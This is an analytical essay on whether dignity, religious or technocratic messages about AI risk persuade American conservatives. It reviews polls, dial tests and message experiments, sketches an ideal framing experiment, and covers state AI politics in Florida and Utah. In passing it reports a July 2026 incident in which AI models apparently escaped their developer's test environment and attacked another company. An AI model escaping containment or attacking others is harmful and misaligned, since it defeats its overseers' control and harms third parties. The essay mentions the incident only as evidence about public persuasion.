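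Hawley was speaking to people who largely agreed with him. *The right’s looming war over AI*, an opinion piece in the evangelical magazine WORLD, noted that he was far from the only speaker to attack transhumanism. It also reported that Rachel Bovard, one of the organizers, opened the conference by defining conservatism in terms of human dignity. But conference-goers are activists, so it would be useful to know whether ordinary conservatives respond to the same ideas.

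The survey didn't measure support for Hawley's claim about transhumanism, because the institute cut that claim from the passage. Hawley had said that the AI revolution was "proceeding on transhumanist lines" and then that it was working against the working man. The institute dropped the first claim and ran the sentences together. The 44% who agreed were endorsing a populist complaint about workers, elites and America that didn't mention transhumanism, creatures or God.

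### Why Leo came first

The survey's version of Leo's statement also left out its religious setting. The statement comes from the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum 2025”* (2025), which he sent to a meeting in Rome of people developing AI for the Church's mission. He wrote that human inventiveness comes from God and that technological innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". In his message "the Church" called on builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, while voters read only that builders "should" do so.

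The institute had a good reason for this cut, since a reference to the Church would have revealed who was speaking. But the remaining two sentences mention neither God nor human dignity, and an atheist could have written them. "Reverence for life" might appeal to opponents of abortion, and "solidarity" is a standard term in Catholic social teaching, though trade unionists use it just as often.

The statement is also very hard for voters to oppose, because Leo asks people who build AI to be conscientious and to make systems that reflect justice. An accelerationist can agree with that. In the original message, Leo was encouraging people to build AI, and his remark about taking part in creation is closer to the Christian case for invention than to a call for restraint. The 28-point gap between Leo and Andreessen is therefore a poor measure of how many voters prefer caution to speed.

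Andreessen's statement, by contrast, makes several claims, and voters who accepted some of them could still reject others. He ranked AI with electricity and microchips and probably above them, denied that it is a risk to fear, and called its development an obligation to "our children". His appeal was also openly moral, and it came last. Altman's promise of faster scientific progress, which is cooler in tone and more limited, did 6 points better.

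Toscano and Stone conclude that voters agree much more with calls for careful stewardship of AI, "or even condemnation", than with expansive praise. They are right about stewardship, at least when it isn't tied to a law, but the evidence on condemnation is weaker. Hawley's attack beat Altman's optimism by only 44% to 38%, and 18% disagreed with each. Since 71% of the same voters held a negative view of AI, many people who dislike the technology evidently did not agree with Hawley's description of it.

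A different choice of quotations could have produced a different order. A survey today could compare Leo's later call to "disarm" AI with a modest industry promise to help doctors find tumours, and the industry message might well win. The institute could also have tested a technocratic version of Leo's statement, with the same length and structure: "Builders of AI should make risk assessment a central part of their work. They should develop systems that meet strict standards of safety, security and reliability." If 60% agreed with that as well, Leo's moral vocabulary would not have increased agreement.

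Another part of the survey hints at how voters respond to dangers presented without moral vocabulary. Toscano and Stone described five harms in plain terms and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties.

| Harm | Support penalties |
|---|---|
| AI convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| AI gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
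| AI causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| AI gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Respondents supported penalties as much for a machine going rogue or a terrorist using a chatbot, both standard examples in technocratic discussions of AI risk, as for a teenager's suicide. Toscano and Stone add that voters in the Republican states they studied often supported penalties more strongly than voters nationally, especially for the suicide and the two large-scale harms. This counts against the idea that conservatives will ignore catastrophic risk unless it is framed in terms of dignity or faith. But the questions described concrete events that had already happened. People who want to punish a company after a blackout may still be unconcerned when an expert puts the chance of one at 5%.

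Hiding the names was a sensible way to test the words by themselves, but it also removed the effect of the messenger, which a campaigner quoting the Pope at a rally usually can't do. In Pennsylvania in August 2026, after Leo's public quarrel with Trump, 75% of Democrats but 40% of Republicans viewed Leo favorably, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV drew Trump's ire when he condemned the war* (2026). Hawley's name would probably have the opposite effect, raising agreement among Republicans and lowering it among Democrats. A ranking with names attached might put Hawley first among Trump voters. The Institute for Family Studies called Leo "by far the most popular spokesman" among Utah voters, but those voters didn't know the words were his.

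### Jobs, children and faith

Hawley's policies seem more popular than his rhetoric. In the same survey, 76% of voters wanted the federal government to make employers report layoffs caused by AI, which is close to one of the demands in his speech. 44% agreed with his description of AI as working against the working man. The form of the questions may explain some of the gap, since people could easily stay neutral on a quotation. But the gap still suggests that many voters will back a populist's law without accepting his account of who is to blame.

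About half of the voters surveyed worried that AI would take their job within two years, with 24% a little worried and 27% fairly or very worried. Another 47% were not worried at all. The remaining 2% said AI had already taken their job, though Toscano and Stone warn against treating this as a count of jobs lost to AI. Voters with college degrees worried less than others.

The institute also asked registered voters with children at home what worried them about their children's future.

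| Worry | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 51% |
| Safety from crime | 50% |
| Quality of education | 47% |
| Mental health and happiness | 42% |
| How technology is changing childhood | 39% |
| What AI means for their job prospects | 38% |
| The country's political direction | 38% |
| Society's morals | 33% |
| Passing on religious practice | 26% |
| Climate change | 21% |

In the survey, 38% of parents worried about AI and their children's careers, while 26% worried about passing on religious practice. A campaigner with little time to address a mixed group of parents should probably talk about work before faith. The figures are less helpful for an audience of churchgoers, because the 26% is a share of all parents, including those who have no religion to pass on. If 60% of the parents were religious and only they worried about passing on religious practice, 43% of religious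 parents would have that worry, which is more than the 38% of all parents who worried about AI and careers.

The list also understates concern about AI, since its only AI option was about careers. A mother who feared that a chatbot would become her son's closest friend could only tick technology or mental health, or leave both blank. Asked directly, 63% of voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, including 23% who would allow it in exceptional cases. 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, the highest support for any AI policy that Toscano and Stone report.

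### The candidate experiment

The most careful part of the survey was a randomized experiment about elections. Toscano and Stone told each voter about one hypothetical candidate for the voter's own district in 2026. The candidate was either a Democrat or a Republican and took one of three positions:

- supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harms to children
- supporting laws that limit state regulation of AI
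- supporting faster permits for power generation for AI data centres

Roughly 1,000 voters saw each of the six versions, then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone subtracted the share who said less likely from the share who said more likely, so a positive score means the position seemed to help.

Liability for harms to children helped nearly everywhere. Trump voters and Harris voters both rewarded it, nationally and in the six states with extra interviews, and Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who took this position. (The Trump group also includes conservatives who didn't vote in 2024, and the Harris group includes liberals who didn't.)

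Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but those in the six focus states were more negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. Toscano and Stone therefore sorted the states by Trump's 2024 vote share into 17 red, 17 purple and 16 blue, with Washington, DC, among the blue. Trump voters in red states reacted very negatively to a Republican who supported preemption, while those in blue states favoured such a candidate. Faster permits for power plants mattered much less to Republicans, and a candidate in a red state who backed them lost very little support, if any.

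Each person saw a randomly chosen candidate, so the groups should be alike on average, and a large difference between their answers must come from the descriptions. This makes the experiment more informative than a poll asking whether AI will affect people's vote. The red-state result still needs some caution, because Toscano and Stone grouped the states after noticing that Republicans in their focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and a pattern found this way is more likely to be a fluke than one predicted beforehand. The sample is also split into 36 groups (two candidate parties, three positions, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state), with an average of only about 170 people in each. The margin of error for a group that size is roughly 12 points either way, though the red-state groups are probably bigger because of the extra interviews.

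The institute's headlines overstate its results. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* predicts that Republicans who push policies to speed up AI will face these voters' opposition "at the ballot box". But supporting new power plants for data centres, a clearly accelerationist policy, hardly hurt a Republican candidate in the experiment. The finding is about preemption, which a conservative may dislike because it takes power away from his state, whatever he thinks of AI. Toscano and Stone also write that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" are winners for elected officials, although the blue-state Republicans in their survey liked candidates who supported preemption. Supporting it could therefore help a candidate in a Republican primary in California, if not in the general election.

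No version of the candidate opposed preemption. Voters who dislike a candidate who supports preemption would probably prefer one who opposes it, but the survey did not measure how strong that preference would be. The survey also tested liability only for harms to children. A law making companies liable for harms to adults might be less popular, so some of the support for liability may be support for child protection.

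Even a perfect version of this experiment would compare policies rather than framings, because all six candidates took a position without giving a reason for it. A Republican who supports liability because every child bears God's image might do better in Tennessee than one who cites a panel of engineers, or might do just as well. To find out, the institute would have had to keep the position fixed and vary the reason.

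The most serious doubt about the size of the effects comes from the form of the question. Toscano and Stone advise readers to take reports of changed votes "with a grain of salt", but they also describe the results as genuine causal estimates. That second description is too strong, because Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people who are asked how something changed their attitude often report what their attitude is. Someone who already intends to vote Republican and likes the idea of protecting children may answer "more likely" to a question about a Republican who supports liability, even though his vote was never in doubt. Barari et al. (2025) describe the same problem in their study of Donald Trump's criminal indictments, where people who said the charges made them more supportive of Trump may have meant that they supported him despite the charges.

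Random assignment lets Toscano and Stone compare how much voters like each position, but a score of +30 doesn't mean that 30% of votes would move. A red-state Republican who answers "less likely" may still vote for his party's candidate, particularly as the question named no opponent.

Graham and Coppock suggest asking people what their attitude is now and then what it would be if they had never learned the information. The institute could also have told only a random half of the voters about the candidate's AI position and compared how the two halves said they would vote. Voters would then not have had to judge how much their own minds had changed.

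## Trials that compare messages: dial tests and survey experiments

Toscano and Stone compared famous people's statements and candidates' positions, but they never gave voters the same position with different reasons for it. Other researchers came closer by testing AI messages against one another. Messages about concrete harms and a real incident did better than messages about extinction or warnings from the heads of AI companies. The dignity framing has one favourable result, from small focus groups, and it did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. No published experiment isolates the effect of religious language about AI on religious voters. Experiments on other political issues suggest that the effect would be about one percentage point.

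### The dial tests of July and August 2026

In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial while they listen to a message to show which moments they like and dislike. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes two rounds of tests that the research firm held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

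The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had relied on similar authorities, including Musk and Altman, in their letter to President Trump.

The warning may have failed because of who delivered it rather than because of its technocratic language. Musk, Altman and Amodei all run companies that sell the technology they warn about, so listeners can suspect them of advertising its power. Engagious didn't test the same warning from someone with no stake in the industry, such as a retired general or a university engineer.

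AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in July, AI models left their developer's test environment and attacked another company. Engagious replaced the three executives in the August script with this story and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and they no longer saw talk of future catastrophe as fearmongering.

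The incident has nothing to do with dignity or faith, so if it was the reason conservatives changed their minds, they had wanted evidence more than different moral language.

Engagious also dropped its July script's claim that AI makes people dumber. The claim did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it had made *them* dumber, though they did worry about children. The August replacement, "AI is dehumanizing", scored much better, and a bit more so with liberals than with conservatives.

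That is encouraging for the dignity framing in general, but not for the idea that it works especially well with conservatives. The alternative was also weak, because telling people that a product they use has made them stupid is close to an insult. Beating that claim doesn't show that "dehumanizing" would beat a message about jobs or bioweapons. The word isn't religious either, since people also use it to describe call centres and airport queues.

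Participants supported six policies in July whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- an off switch for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

A campaigner who wants only these laws may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill them. In both rounds, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Even after hearing about the dangers, they accepted regulation only grudgingly. Some liberals had doubts about enforcement, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Whether the speaker quotes Genesis or a panel of engineers, a speech that ends with a call for regulation may lose conservatives who would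 have accepted an off switch.

Some conservative men worried that rules would bind the United States but not China. Most of them still supported a binding international agreement, which is the opposite of what Peter Thiel concluded from the same worry.

All of this is weak evidence. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores in its summary, so readers can't tell how large an improvement "much better" describes. If, for example, 20 conservatives had taken part in each round and the number who took catastrophic risk seriously had risen from 8 to 12, the change could easily be due to chance. People in a focus group also hear one another's opinions, so one horrified participant can affect the rest.

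The firm also made several changes at once. It added the incident and the claim about dehumanization, rewrote other messages, and admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by citing *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Perhaps the admission made sceptics more receptive, and the incident mattered less than Engagious believes. To find out, the firm would have had to assign people at random to scripts that differed only in the incident.

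### Whether the incident changed national opinion

Polls taken after July show that the public is worried, but they don't show a sudden change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. These figures would be evidence of an effect only if the same pollsters had asked the same questions before July and found less concern.

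The closest comparison shows no sign of a jump in the share of people who think AI is developing too fast. An October AP-NORC poll covered by Scripps News found about the same share as Pew had found in February. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a change of a few points, but a large national shift should have been visible.

Other surveys found a change over a longer period. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. We can't attribute these changes to one event in July, because pollsters measured them over a year or more,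 when people were also hearing about layoffs, data centres and chatbots.

The dial tests and the polls are compatible if few people knew about the incident. Most of Engagious' participants learned of it from the script. The story may be very persuasive when a campaigner tells it but have little effect on national opinion because most people haven't heard it.

### Jobs, children and weapons

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, nine months before the incident. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four random messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

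This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale someone who dislikes AI can give every message top marks. Each person saw each of the 18 messages about three times, for 60 showings in all, so the researchers could compare the messages closely with a fairly small sample.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst on average.

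The abstract overstates this last result. It lists existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the body of the paper, Trippenbach and colleagues write that it was the worst or second-worst theme for *most* groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

None of the six themes tested was dignity, human control or faith, although the paper's conclusion lists dignity among the concerns that campaigners should start from. In earlier focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often talked about respect and about being replaceable. A jobs message may succeed because people fear for their income, because they fear becoming useless, or both, and a campaigner who wants to talk about the dignity of work would need to know which.

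The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trump voters therefore don't seem to reject catastrophic risk as a subject, which fits Toscano and Stone's results on penalties for AI companies. They may respond to a danger that involves a human enemy but not to one in which a machine acts alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the poor showing of existential risk with terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. This doesn't fit their results very well, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better. Their explanation that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind fits better. It also suggests that the ranking may be out of date, because in October 2025 nobody could yet point to an AI system that had escaped a test and attacked a company.

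A forced ranking can't show whether any message persuades people. One of the 18 messages has to come first and another last, whether all of them would make people more willing to act or none would. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer petitions than you'd expect from its score.

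A smaller study, *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M., did include human control. It asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 possible concerns. The three that worried them most were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Both superintelligence and handing more and more control to AI systems worried them less. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, similarly concluded from the Quinnipiac University Poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. When a speaker says that humans must stay in control, many listeners may therefore think first of governments and scammers.

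Neither conservatism nor religiosity predicted people's overall concern in that study. Spirituality did, but only slightly. The randomized part of the study compared short descriptions of each concern with longer ones, not different kinds of reasons.

### What FrameWorks tested

The largest set of experiments comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that advises nonprofits on how to talk about social problems. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments. The others took part in interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey. The institute ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so some respondents answered before ChatGPT was released.

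FrameWorks mainly wanted people to understand that AI systems learn from data about an unequal society and can repeat its injustices. Its experiments tested appeals to fairness, rights and justice, along with messages about responsibility, corporate power and personal data. They also tested several metaphors, including AI as an echo or an amplifier of society's biases. Each respondent read one message or none and then answered questions. FrameWorks converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and reported the percentage change compared with people who had read nothing.

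| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |

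The echo metaphor clearly worked only when the message also mentioned power. That fits the populist complaint of Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders that a few people control AI, though neither would frame it in terms of biased data.

FrameWorks recommends appealing to justice but published no effect size for that appeal. It also asked about support for policies, such as a new federal commission to regulate AI, but published effects only on people's understanding of AI. The figures therefore don't show that any message increased support for a law.

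Some of the published effects may also be flukes. The institute tested 32 messages with five sets of questions. If it compared every message with the control group on every set, it made 160 comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual test of significance even if no message had any effect.

There are no results by party or ideology. About 40% of respondents were Republicans or leaned Republican, so only about 90 of the roughly 225 people who read each message were on the Republican side. That is too few to measure a modest difference between the parties. Many of the messages mention harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", which conservatives might hear as left-wing language, so the averages could hide a negative effect among Republicans.

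The institute tested no message about dignity or faith. The closest was its appeal to rights, based on the claim that all people have fundamental rights wherever they come from and whatever they earn. A Catholic bishop could agree with that claim, but the message also calls for corporate accountability and gives no reason why people have these rights.

The FrameWorks Institute also advises communicators to say that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. FrameWorks counts that as a success because it wants people to think about bias instead of dystopias, but the finding should worry anyone who wants to combine dignity with warnings about loss of control.

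Religious speakers, including Pope Leo, often make the same point to defend human uniqueness. If FrameWorks is right, a pastor who begins this way may calm the fear he later wants to raise. The reassurance would also be mistaken, since a system can break into a company's computers without having feelings. He could avoid this by saying from the start that the machine isn't a person but can still do things no person intended.

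### Religious messages on AI and on other issues

Other recent studies of AI are related to the religious question but don't answer it. *God or the Machine?* uses surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans to explore whether religiosity goes with negative views of AI, and whether belief in the image of God or dislike of "playing God" helps explain the link. It measures existing beliefs, not responses to a message. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) includes randomized experiments. In one, researchers varied how autonomous an imaginary assistant was, then measured how threatened people felt and whether they wanted to ban advanced AI. A framing experiment would instead keep the facts about the machine the same and vary the reason given for caring about them.

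The best available guide is therefore research on other subjects. For *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, Sarkar and Coppock (2026) obtained the original data from 43 studies and analysed it all the same way. The studies covered immigration, climate change, redistribution, violence and other issues, but not AI. Nearly all the messages were Christian or Muslim.

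| Comparison | Average effect | Standard error | Spread between contexts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 1 point | 1 point | 4 points |
| Religious message against a similar secular one | 1 point | 1 point | 2 points |
| Endorsement by a religious leader against none | 1 point | 1 point | 3 points |

The middle row matters most here because it isolates the religious part of the message, for example by comparing a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity. The religious appeal's average advantage is probably between −1 and 3 points. Because the effect varies between contexts, the advantage for a new subject such as AI could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 5 points.

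Sarkar and Coppock also found no sign that religious messages work better on religious people. The effect was about 1 point both among members of the religion that the message addressed and among everyone else. In the six endorsement studies that allowed the comparison, the more religious participants responded less, by about 3 points, according to the paper's appendix. This is the opposite of what campaigners expect, but with so few studies it may be a fluke.

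AI could be an exception. Most Americans have heard arguments about immigration for decades, but many are still undecided about AI, so a good message may have a larger effect. That is as true of a technocratic message as of a religious one, however. A better objection is that these experiments mostly measure the effect of a single short message. A church that returns to a subject every month for years might have much more influence than a paragraph in a survey.

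The content of a religious message also matters. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* describes an experiment with more than 3,300 adults. Some read an invented article claiming that religious scholars agree God controls the earth's future, some read a nearly identical article saying humans control it, and some read nothing. The article about God made people less concerned about climate change.

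The evangelicals who signed a 2019 statement on AI took the same comfort in God's sovereignty, but their belief that God put humans in charge of the earth could also support restraint. An experiment that mixed these two kinds of religious message could show no overall effect even if each kind had an effect on its own.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would keep the facts and the proposed law the same and change only the reason for supporting the law. Every message could open with the July incident and close with the same bill, such as one requiring independent tests and an off switch. The sentence between them could always end with "so no company has the right to gamble with our lives" but begin in one of four ways.

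| Framing | Beginning of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Religious | "God made every person in his image" |
| Secular dignity | "Every person has a worth beyond any price" |
| Human control | "A free people makes its own decisions" |
| Technocratic | "Many AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe" |

Comparing responses to the religious and secular dignity messages would show what mentioning God adds, and comparing responses to the secular dignity and technocratic messages would show what dignity adds. A fifth group would read no message, to show whether any of the messages persuades people.

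Trials should test several wordings of each framing, because one bad sentence can make the whole framing score poorly. In the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, one message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Religious wordings should be about people's worth rather than whether humans may create AI. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 46.2% rejected the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI, far more than accepted it.

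To separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the messenger, the experimenter should attribute each message at random to a local pastor, an AI researcher or nobody. Some participants would then read a message in which a pastor cites researchers or a researcher cites Genesis. The experiment could add Pope Leo as a messenger for Catholics.

Half the sample should be religious conservatives. The other half should include secular conservatives, religious people who aren't conservative (such as many Black Protestants), and people who are neither. Dreksler and colleagues found that religiosity and right-wing politics were associated with opposite views on regulating AI that might have feelings, so a study of religious conservatives alone couldn't separate their effects. The experimenter should ask about religion in a separate survey a week earlier, because a question about churchgoing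 just before the message would remind everyone of God, including those who read the technocratic version.

The main outcome should be each person's support for the bill, rated from 0 to 100 in the earlier survey and again after the message. The experimenter shouldn't ask people whether the message changed their mind, since they answer that question inaccurately. The experimenter could also offer to send a note to each person's representative, and ask people about the bill again a month later.

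The required sample depends on how large a difference the experimenter wants to be able to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two messages at the usual standard of significance, the number of people per message is about

15.7 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

A standard deviation of 30 points is a reasonable guess, because Sarkar and Coppock's average advantage for religious over secular messages is 0.9 points before rounding, or 0.03 standard deviations. To detect a 3-point difference among religious conservatives, the experimenter would need 15.7 × 30² ÷ 3², or about 1,570 people for each message and 3,100 in total.

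Showing that the difference is *larger* among religious conservatives than among other people takes four times as many respondents, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Adjusting for people's answers to the earlier survey offsets much of this increase. If their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, so the sample can be 64% smaller.

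| Real difference | Two messages, religious conservatives only | With the earlier survey | Two messages, both audiences | With the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 | 400 | 4,500 | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 3,100 | 1,100 | 12,500 | 4,500 |
| 1 point | 28,200 | 10,200 | 112,900 | 40,600 |

A three-point difference is a sensible target, since a much smaller one would hardly affect a campaign's choice of words. Each of the two audiences needs five groups, one for each of the four messages and one that reads nothing. At about 1,130 people per group, that makes 11,300 in all. If a fifth of the people in the first survey didn't return for the second, the experimenter would have to recruit about 14,000. Varying the messenger needn't increase the sample, because each comparison of messages can average over the messengers, but the sample would be too small to judge every pairing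 of messenger and message.

This experiment would be expensive but feasible, since the climate megastudy was much larger. Even a result of zero would be useful, because a margin of error of about 2 points would rule out a large special advantage for religious language. The experiment would probably miss a true advantage of only 1 point.

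## Republican state governments and the 2026 elections

The relevant experiment hasn't been run, so the best evidence from real politics is the record of laws and votes. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, made moral arguments for regulating AI, and both met resistance within their own party. In the November 2026 midterms, voters turned against data centres almost everywhere they could, and against Republicans of nearly every kind, including those AI safety groups had supported. It's hard to find a law or election result that clearly changed because somebody talked about dignity, faith or human control.

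### The fight over preemption

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's spending and tax bill. A state that passed AI regulations would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

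Republican senators disliked preemption less than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was going to lose anyway. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and gave up in December.

Trump then acted alone. LexisNexis' *Trump's One National Rule for AI & More* (2025) reported his complaint that companies couldn't be expected to get "50 Approvals" whenever they wanted to do something, and said a draft of his order relied on suing states and withholding federal funds. The order he signed on 11 December set up a team of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some broadband money at risk for states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

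Trump's order could threaten state laws but not cancel them, because only Congress or a court can do that. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law, and told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. That exemption gave social conservatives part of what they wanted, but it was a promise about a bill that didn't exist yet.

Social conservatives opposed their own party's leaders on the moratorium partly because they had been winning in state legislatures. Texas, for example, had required pornography sites to check users' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld that law four days before the Senate vote. Congress had passed nothing comparable on chatbots, so the moratorium would have ended state protections without replacing them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, feared it would let technology companies keep exploiting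 children, artists and conservatives. Others, such as Steve Bannon, objected to the companies' power.

An appeal to human dignity can support all of these objections, but each can also be made without one. For example, a libertarian who thinks the federal government should leave Texas alone would also have voted no. The moratorium's defeat is therefore good evidence that a broad alliance opposed it, but we can't infer much from it about which argument united that alliance.

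Republican voters were also open to regulation before most of the religious campaigning began. Eichen and colleagues polled Americans in April 2025, a month before the evangelical letter to Trump and the election of Pope Leo. They found that 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation. This somewhat overstates the agreement, given the 12-point gap, though they found no significant effect of party after adjusting for ideology, age and other traits.

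Talk of dignity wasn't confined to the right or to religious people either. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach*, an essay about AI as an election issue, describes much of the popular debate in 2025 as humans versus machines, in which having to talk to an AI customer-support agent is an affront to dignity.

### Florida

DeSantis announced his plans on 4 December 2025, a week before Trump signed the order. The first part was an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" covering data privacy, parental controls, consumer protection and the use of people's names and likenesses, as set out in Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* (2025). The second part would keep residents from having to pay for the power demands of the largest data centres and let local governments refuse to have them.

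The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) was mostly about consumers. In it, DeSantis said he wanted to protect "privacy, security, and quality of life", language that a governor of either party could have used. His speeches were more dramatic. Florida Phoenix's *'Age of darkness and deceit'* (2025) quoted him warning of an "age of darkness and deceit", and Bloomberg Government's *Florida's DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025) reported that he mocked people who think the right policy is to "just give Big Tech whatever they want".

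Later that month DeSantis also made an openly religious argument. He rejected the transhumanist idea that machines might supplant people, saying that God had endowed humans, but not computers, with rights. This resembles the Southern Baptists' argument from the image of God, but also draws on the language of the Declaration of Independence. Florida is therefore an example of a prominent Republican using the dignity framing to support a specific bill, though he also made arguments about children, privacy, electricity and corporate power.

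Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, filed the bill of rights as SB 482 on 22 December. It would have defined rights for Floridians, required companies to be open with users, and given people ways to sue, according to Martinez in *Mind the Gap*. Jax Today's *AI 'Bill of Rights' proposed in Florida Senate* (2025) noted that it also included steps to keep "harmful" content from minors. The Florida Senate passed the bill by a large majority, but the House, which Republicans also controlled, never passed it.

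Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* that the House had left AI rules to the federal government for two years. Since the federal government hadn't made many rules, this amounted to having none. Trump's order presumably encouraged the House to wait, without the federal government having to sue. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because the House was already deferring to Washington before Trump signed it. DeSantis had also been quarrelling with the House's leaders over other matters, so some members may have been voting against him more than against the bill.

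The governor had more success with data centres, where he could talk about electricity bills and local control. A Florida law on them took effect on 1 July 2026 (Action News Jax, *These new Florida laws take effect July 1*, 2026), while the part of his program most closely connected to human dignity failed. One state in one year can't prove that electricity bills are a more persuasive argument than dignity. Chatbot companies and data centre builders may not have lobbied equally hard, and a rule about power bills is easier to write. Still, the moral argument was not enough to get the harder bill through a Republican legislature.

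### Utah

Utah is stronger evidence that conservatives will regulate AI, though it gives less support to the idea that the framing is the reason. Governor Spencer Cox, a Latter-day Saint, signed the state's first general AI law in 2024. It made businesses disclose their use of generative AI in some circumstances and created an office to study the technology and advise on rules. In 2025 he signed another law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and limits the sale of what users tell them.

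In December 2025, Cox launched what he called a "pro-human" AI initiative. He wanted AI to serve human flourishing, and he has criticized attempts to stop states from protecting children from harmful products. His language fits the dignity and human-control framings fairly well, but the initiative can't have caused the laws passed in the two years before it. Those laws are mostly about disclosure and privacy, and legislators could have voted for them as ordinary consumer protection without thinking about human dignity.

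The White House intervened more directly in Utah than in most states. In February 2026 it told state senators that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children, and would have protected employees who reported problems. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

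HB 286 combined child safety, for parents, with catastrophic risk, for people who worry about runaway AI. Campaigners want to join these two issues, and the bill did so in a very religious state whose governor talks about being pro-human. That wasn't enough to overcome opposition from a Republican president. Perhaps some legislators would have hesitated anyway, since a law on frontier models is harder to defend in a state where no frontier company is based. Still, the bill's failure suggests that public sympathy, even in a friendly state, may not be enough when the White House objects.

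### How much AI mattered in November

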